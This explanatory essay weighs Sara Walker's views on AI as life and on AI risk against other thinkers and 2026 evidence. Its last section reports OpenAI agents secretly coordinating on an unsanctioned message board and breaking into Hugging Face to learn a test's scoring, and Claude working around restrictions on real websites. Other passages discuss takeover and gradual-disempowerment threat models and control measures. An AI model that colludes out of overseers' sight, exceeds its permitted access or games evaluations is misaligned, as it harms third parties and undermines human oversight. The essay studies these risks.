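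How people should treat AI is a separate question. Fridman worried that people would torture and kill conscious machines because they refused to recognize that the machines were conscious. Walker answered that people already do this "quite a lot anyway", and that even vegetarians eat living things. In her view, then, being alive doesn't automatically protect something from harm. If AI systems deserve moral consideration, it must be for another reason, such as an ability to suffer.

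### Is life a kind of computation?

Walker does not believe that life is computation, a view held by many people who think software could be alive. She told Fridman that she sees computation "at the top of reality, not at the base", because it appeared only after billions of years of evolution and happens only in some objects.

She illustrated this with an example from the mathematician John Conway. A string of lights in a barn, programmed with the right simple rule, might be able to carry out any computation. The lights compute because a person who understood the theory chose the rule and set the starting pattern, so Walker would not call that ability a property of the lights. She makes the same objection to claims that chemistry or the laws of physics can compute anything, since somebody always has to prepare the system first.

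In April Cashin-Garbutt's 2025 interview, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, takes nearly the opposite view. He believes life arises when things in a universe that permits computation evolve to copy themselves and compute. He isn't sure life and intelligence differ at all. A living thing has to predict its surroundings, including other living things, so evolution selects for intelligence from the start.

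His argument draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s what a machine would need to make another as complex as itself. In von Neumann's design, one part builds whatever the instructions on a tape describe, and another part copies the tape. If the tape describes both parts, the machine can reproduce. Cells work in much the same way, with DNA as the tape, the ribosome as the builder and the enzyme DNA polymerase as the copier. Von Neumann showed that the builder is a general-purpose computer, and Agüera y Arcas concludes that anything that reproduces like this must compute.

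He also described an experiment in which his team added random noise to a system that could compute but contained no self-copying programs. Such programs appeared anyway. This is good evidence that replication can arise without anyone designing it, but Walker could reply that the team supplied the computer, just as Conway's programmer supplied the rule for the lights. Agüera y Arcas would say that the laws of physics supply it in nature. Whether lifeless chemistry can do anything like computing before there are cells is part of the unsolved problem of how life began, so the experiment doesn't decide between them.

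Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, a program that evolves and copies itself is alive whatever its ancestry, but a chatbot that people copy has a weaker claim. Walker counts both as life because both descend from life. Walker and Agüera y Arcas are closer on ethics. He told Cashin-Garbutt that current AI systems are "not fundamentally different from us", but that a framework of AI rights does not necessarily follow.

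### From 2021 to 2025

Walker held much of this position before ChatGPT existed. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, she said that AGI would emerge from technology as a planetary phenomenon that includes people, and that she did not expect anyone to build "AI in a box". She said people might become something like "the DNA for AI", a foundation that later forms of life keep and build on. She also expected that life would not be explained in terms of computation.

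By 2024 she was comparing the language model, rather than humanity, to a genetic system, and she located collective intelligence inside the machine. This is compatible with her 2021 statement, which rejected the idea of a self-contained mind, because she was now describing an archive of what society knows. But language models had evidently given her a more concrete idea of what AI is.

In 2025 she put more weight on how AI differs from people. She published an essay, *Why the Physics Underlying Life is Fundamental and Computation is Not*, with Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. That August she brought up her old title "A.I. Is Life" with Bailey and said she doesn't mean it as people usually do. "I don't think we're building human-like intelligences," she said. "It's something else entirely." She warned that people can get confused and credit language models with properties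 the models lack. A month later, in The Generalist's *What Makes Something Alive?*, she spent about seven minutes on whether language models qualify as life and discussed what she sees as fundamental differences between computation and physical construction.

She also told Bailey she thinks that if researchers could build a brain from chemicals and teach it the kinds of algorithms they now teach computers, its capabilities would be "much more impressive than what we see now". This seems at odds with her insistence to Fridman that life is not chemical, but the two views are compatible, since life could exist in many materials while some work better than others. Her prediction about chemical brains is untested.

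## What did she say about the dangers of AI, and do her reasons hold?

Walker thinks AI is dangerous. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, she said that "the rapid rate is scary" and listed the uses of AI that frightened her: deepfakes, control of weapons, child sexual abuse material, and hoaxes in which someone is told that a loved one has died or been kidnapped. She wanted new laws, and guardrails on the technology to stop people from abusing it.

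But she dismissed the idea of a "super machine in a box" that is smart and kills everybody. She called it "a bad science fiction narrative" and said it does not fit any of the technologies people are building. She was also skeptical when Fridman brought up a benevolent AI that multiplies countries' economic output by ten. She replied that these are "human questions" and that she did not expect people to hand them over to a machine.

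Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a prominent defender of the story Walker rejects. In RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), he said that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. He believes that nobody will be able to control AI once it exceeds human intelligence, and that the unintended consequences could be catastrophic even if neither the machine nor its makers are malicious.

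Walker gave Fridman three reasons for her view in 2024. She said that AGI would have the same power to understand the world that people already have, that AI is part of a system that includes people, and that she could not see how power would shift to machines unless somebody tried to make it happen. When she spoke with Bailey in August 2025, she complained that people too often call the future "inevitable" and hoped they would "make good choices about what future they want," but she did not discuss catastrophe or regulation.

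### Fear as an immune response

Walker also told Fridman that the story is so popular because humans have always been afraid of their technologies and need a while to catch up with each new one. She described talk of an AI doomsday as society's "immune response" to the harms it can see coming. "We're over scaring ourselves," she said, but she thought it was good that the fright makes people act more quickly.

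She did not rule out that AI threatens human existence in some way. She doubted that anyone would understand how it might do so for "another century or two, if ever", but she was certain that the current descriptions are wrong. We can know that an explanation is wrong without having the right one, but only with good evidence against it, so whether her certainty is justified depends largely on her three reasons.

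Some evidence supports the idea that alarm leads to action. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that legislators drafted bills to constrain the most powerful models. By its account, people then moved on and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The developers never paused, and alarm that fades while the danger is still growing is not much use as an immune response.

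The response also has to fit the threat. A pause on training more powerful models would do little about fake kidnapping calls, because criminals can already make them with existing models. So fear of extinction may speed up laws, but not the ones Walker wants. Her metaphor also can't show that the fear is exaggerated, because both mild and fatal infections can cause a fever.

### What a universal explainer can and cannot do

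Walker's claim about AGI comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that is understandable. In a May 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Sara Walker on Life as No One Knows It*, she said that a shared network of grants had introduced her to the research he was doing with the physicist Chiara Marletto. She took seriously their definition of information as something that can be copied from one physical medium to another.

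Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is modelled on the theory of computation. A basic pocket calculator can do only arithmetic, but any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory, so there is no higher class of computer. Deutsch thinks understanding works the same way. Other animals are largely limited to the know-how in their genes, whereas people can guess at new explanations, criticize them and keep the ones that survive. If people can explain anything that has an explanation, no other mind can explain more. It can only be faster or have a better memory, and people can add to their speed and memory with tools.

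Walker concluded from this that AGI would also be a universal explainer, so its reach would be no broader than a person's. She said a computer might be much more efficient at something like prime factorization without being smarter. She asked whether AI is a "level shift" or enhances human abilities, as telescopes and microscopes enhanced eyesight.

This is a good answer to the common idea that a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can explain a highway to an ant, but if Deutsch is right, an AGI could explain its plans to a person, given enough patience on both sides.

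The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much patience that might take. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

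In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version posted five days later. At the same pace, the shorter one would take less than three days. Deutsch's supporters can fairly say that the proof was always within human reach and that people can now study it. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years, and in any conflict it matters a great deal who works something out first.

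The number of AIs matters as well as their speed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would have needed about a hundred years to do the same amount of work. Anyone with enough computers can copy a program, unlike a human expert, because a program is information under the definition Walker took from Deutsch and Marletto. An AGI that understood exactly as much as one good scientist could therefore work in ten thousand places on its first day.

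Walker's example of prime factorization is more dangerous than it sounds, because much internet encryption is secure only as long as factoring very large numbers is slow. A machine that could factor them quickly would have enormous power over banks and governments, even if it understood nothing that a person couldn't.

We also can't infer much about what a mind wants from Deutsch's argument. People have conquered and enslaved others who had the same capacity to understand the world. Deutsch has a partial reply. He thinks people make moral progress by correcting their errors, as they do in science, and an AGI could learn from the same process. But a mind can understand an argument against killing without caring about it. Walker did not discuss the goals an AGI might have.

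In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Soares compared AI progress to primate evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's, yet humans can do far more, and anyone watching primates evolve would have struggled to say when they were about to cross the line into building a civilization. Soares said nobody knows where such a line lies for AI, or whether there is one. Deutsch also believes that people crossed a line, though he thinks there is no further one above it. Even if he is right, if AI is still below the human line, it could cross it with as little warning as our ancestors did.

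Walker told Bailey that "supposedly superintelligent machines" cannot know everything either. She is right, since the mathematical limits on knowledge that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered apply to machines too. But to outmaneuver people, a machine only has to know more than they do about the matter at hand.

### Does being part of one system protect people?

Fridman suggested that a predator-prey relationship might develop between humans and their creations. Walker called that the "struggle for existence", but returned to her objection to treating AI as a separate species. She argued that the biosphere builds new things on top of old ones and did not eliminate "all of its past history when it invented a new species". She added that people are also augmenting themselves as they build AI.

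Some examples from biology are encouraging. In the Long Now Foundation talk *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google describes people and AI as being in symbiosis. The foundation's director, Rebecca Lendl, introduces the talk as a way to move beyond the question of whether AI will take over. A summary of the talk compares the future role of human thought to the role of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that moved into another cell, and the partnership made complex life possible.

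For now, machines also depend on people to build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centers, so an AI that killed everybody would soon stop working. This is the best practical argument for Walker's position, though it weakens as machines take over more of that work.

Her claim about the biosphere holds for information but not for species. The machinery that translates genes into proteins has lasted for almost four billion years, while the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct. Walker knows this. Earlier in the same conversation she described extinction events as "pinching off an entire causal structure", and in her Noema essay she writes that life has at times failed to keep the planet's climate in balance, "leading to large-scale extinctions." With Bailey she read aloud a passage from her own book that calls individuals and species "temporary aggregates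 of information".

Photosynthesis, one of the early technologies in her essay, is an even better example. Walker notes that the oxygen it released helped multicellular life develop later. But oxygen was also poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. Scientists suspect it killed a great number of them, although microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to be sure. Photosynthesis was a success for the lineage as a whole, even though the microbes that oxygen poisoned were part of that lineage.

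People who fear AI are afraid for human beings, and the survival of the planet's information would not console them. Neanderthals are gone, even though many people today carry some of their DNA. Mitochondria survived, but human mitochondria cannot live outside the cell and have only 37 genes left, while a free-living bacterium usually has thousands. If human thought ends up in a similar position, people will have survived by giving up most of their independence.

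Belonging to the same system also doesn't stop one part from destroying another. A tumor has the same ancestry as the body it kills. Walker is persuasive when she says that people are too quick to see others as enemies, a habit she connected with readiness to launch a nuclear first strike. It would be foolish to start a war with AI because of a metaphor about species. But whether AI is dangerous depends on what it does and who can stop it, and we can't learn either from the word people use for it.

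### Could power shift without anyone wanting it to?

Walker told Fridman that people are currently "maintaining a lot of the balance" between themselves and technology. She said the balance would tip toward technology only if there were "some very bad human actors, which is a real risk," or "some sort of dynamic that favors…", a sentence she did not finish. She added that she did not know how that would play out "without human agency actually trying to put it in that direction."

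Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more fully for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organizations are slow to change how they work. They also reject comparisons between a superintelligent machine and an unaided human brain, because people get their power from their tools, which will include AI when they need to control AI. Companies can monitor a system, limit its access and build in ways to shut it down, even if they are unsure of its goals.

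This argument is much like Walker's comparison with telescopes, and it supports her doubt that machines would simply take over. It doesn't depend on AI being weak, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. But Walker can't use all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassuring largely because they expect institutions to have time to adapt, whereas Walker told Fridman that the present transition is "dramatic" and "happening really fast", and compared it to the origin of life.

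*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, sets out the kind of process she was trying to describe. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI gets better and cheaper at filling these roles, that need shrinks. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a state that gets its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because rich automated companies can also influence the law. Eventually people could lose the power to protect even their basic interests.

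Nobody in this scenario has to want that result. David Krueger, one of the paper's coauthors, said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that competition pushes everyone to produce more and more, even if they might all be happier spending more time with their families.

Walker should find this easier to accept than most people, because her own essay contains a similar case. It describes human-driven climate change as the latest failure to keep the planet in balance, and hardly anyone who burned coal was trying to warm it. She also told Fridman that societies have their own processes above the level of their members, which solve problems so that the larger structure can maintain itself. Such a structure may maintain itself without protecting all its parts, especially those it no longer needs.

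*Gradual Disempowerment* is still a forecast. It assumes that AI will become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, and that voters and governments will fail to respond while they still can. Both assumptions could be wrong, and the legislation Walker wants would be one such response. But the paper gives a plausible answer to her question of how power could shift without anyone pushing it.

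### The agents of 2026

Two reports from 2026 give more direct evidence on the same question, because they describe AI agents doing things nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

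In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

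Neither report shows an AI trying to take over. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had set them, or a better score. A takeover would require them to gain power and keep it while people tried to take it back, and Anthropic could still cut off access. These incidents don't prove Soares's forecast.

They do count against Walker's third reason. No bad human actor was behind the attack on Hugging Face, and no one at OpenAI was trying to steer the agents toward it. A plausible explanation is that developers train agents to get results, and an agent that is very good at this will sometimes find a method its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The attackers were also hundreds of agents working together, which is closer to the "ecosystem" of intelligent systems that Walker prefers to talk about than to a super machine in a box, yet they still broke into another company's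 computers.

This affects her advice as well as her forecast. The guardrails she called for in 2024 were meant to ensure that "people don't abuse" the technology. A law against deepfakes, or a filter that refuses criminal requests, would not have prevented the July incident, because nobody had made a criminal request. Preventing that kind of incident requires restrictions on the agents themselves, such as limits on what they can reach and monitoring that quickly catches them when they get past those limits.
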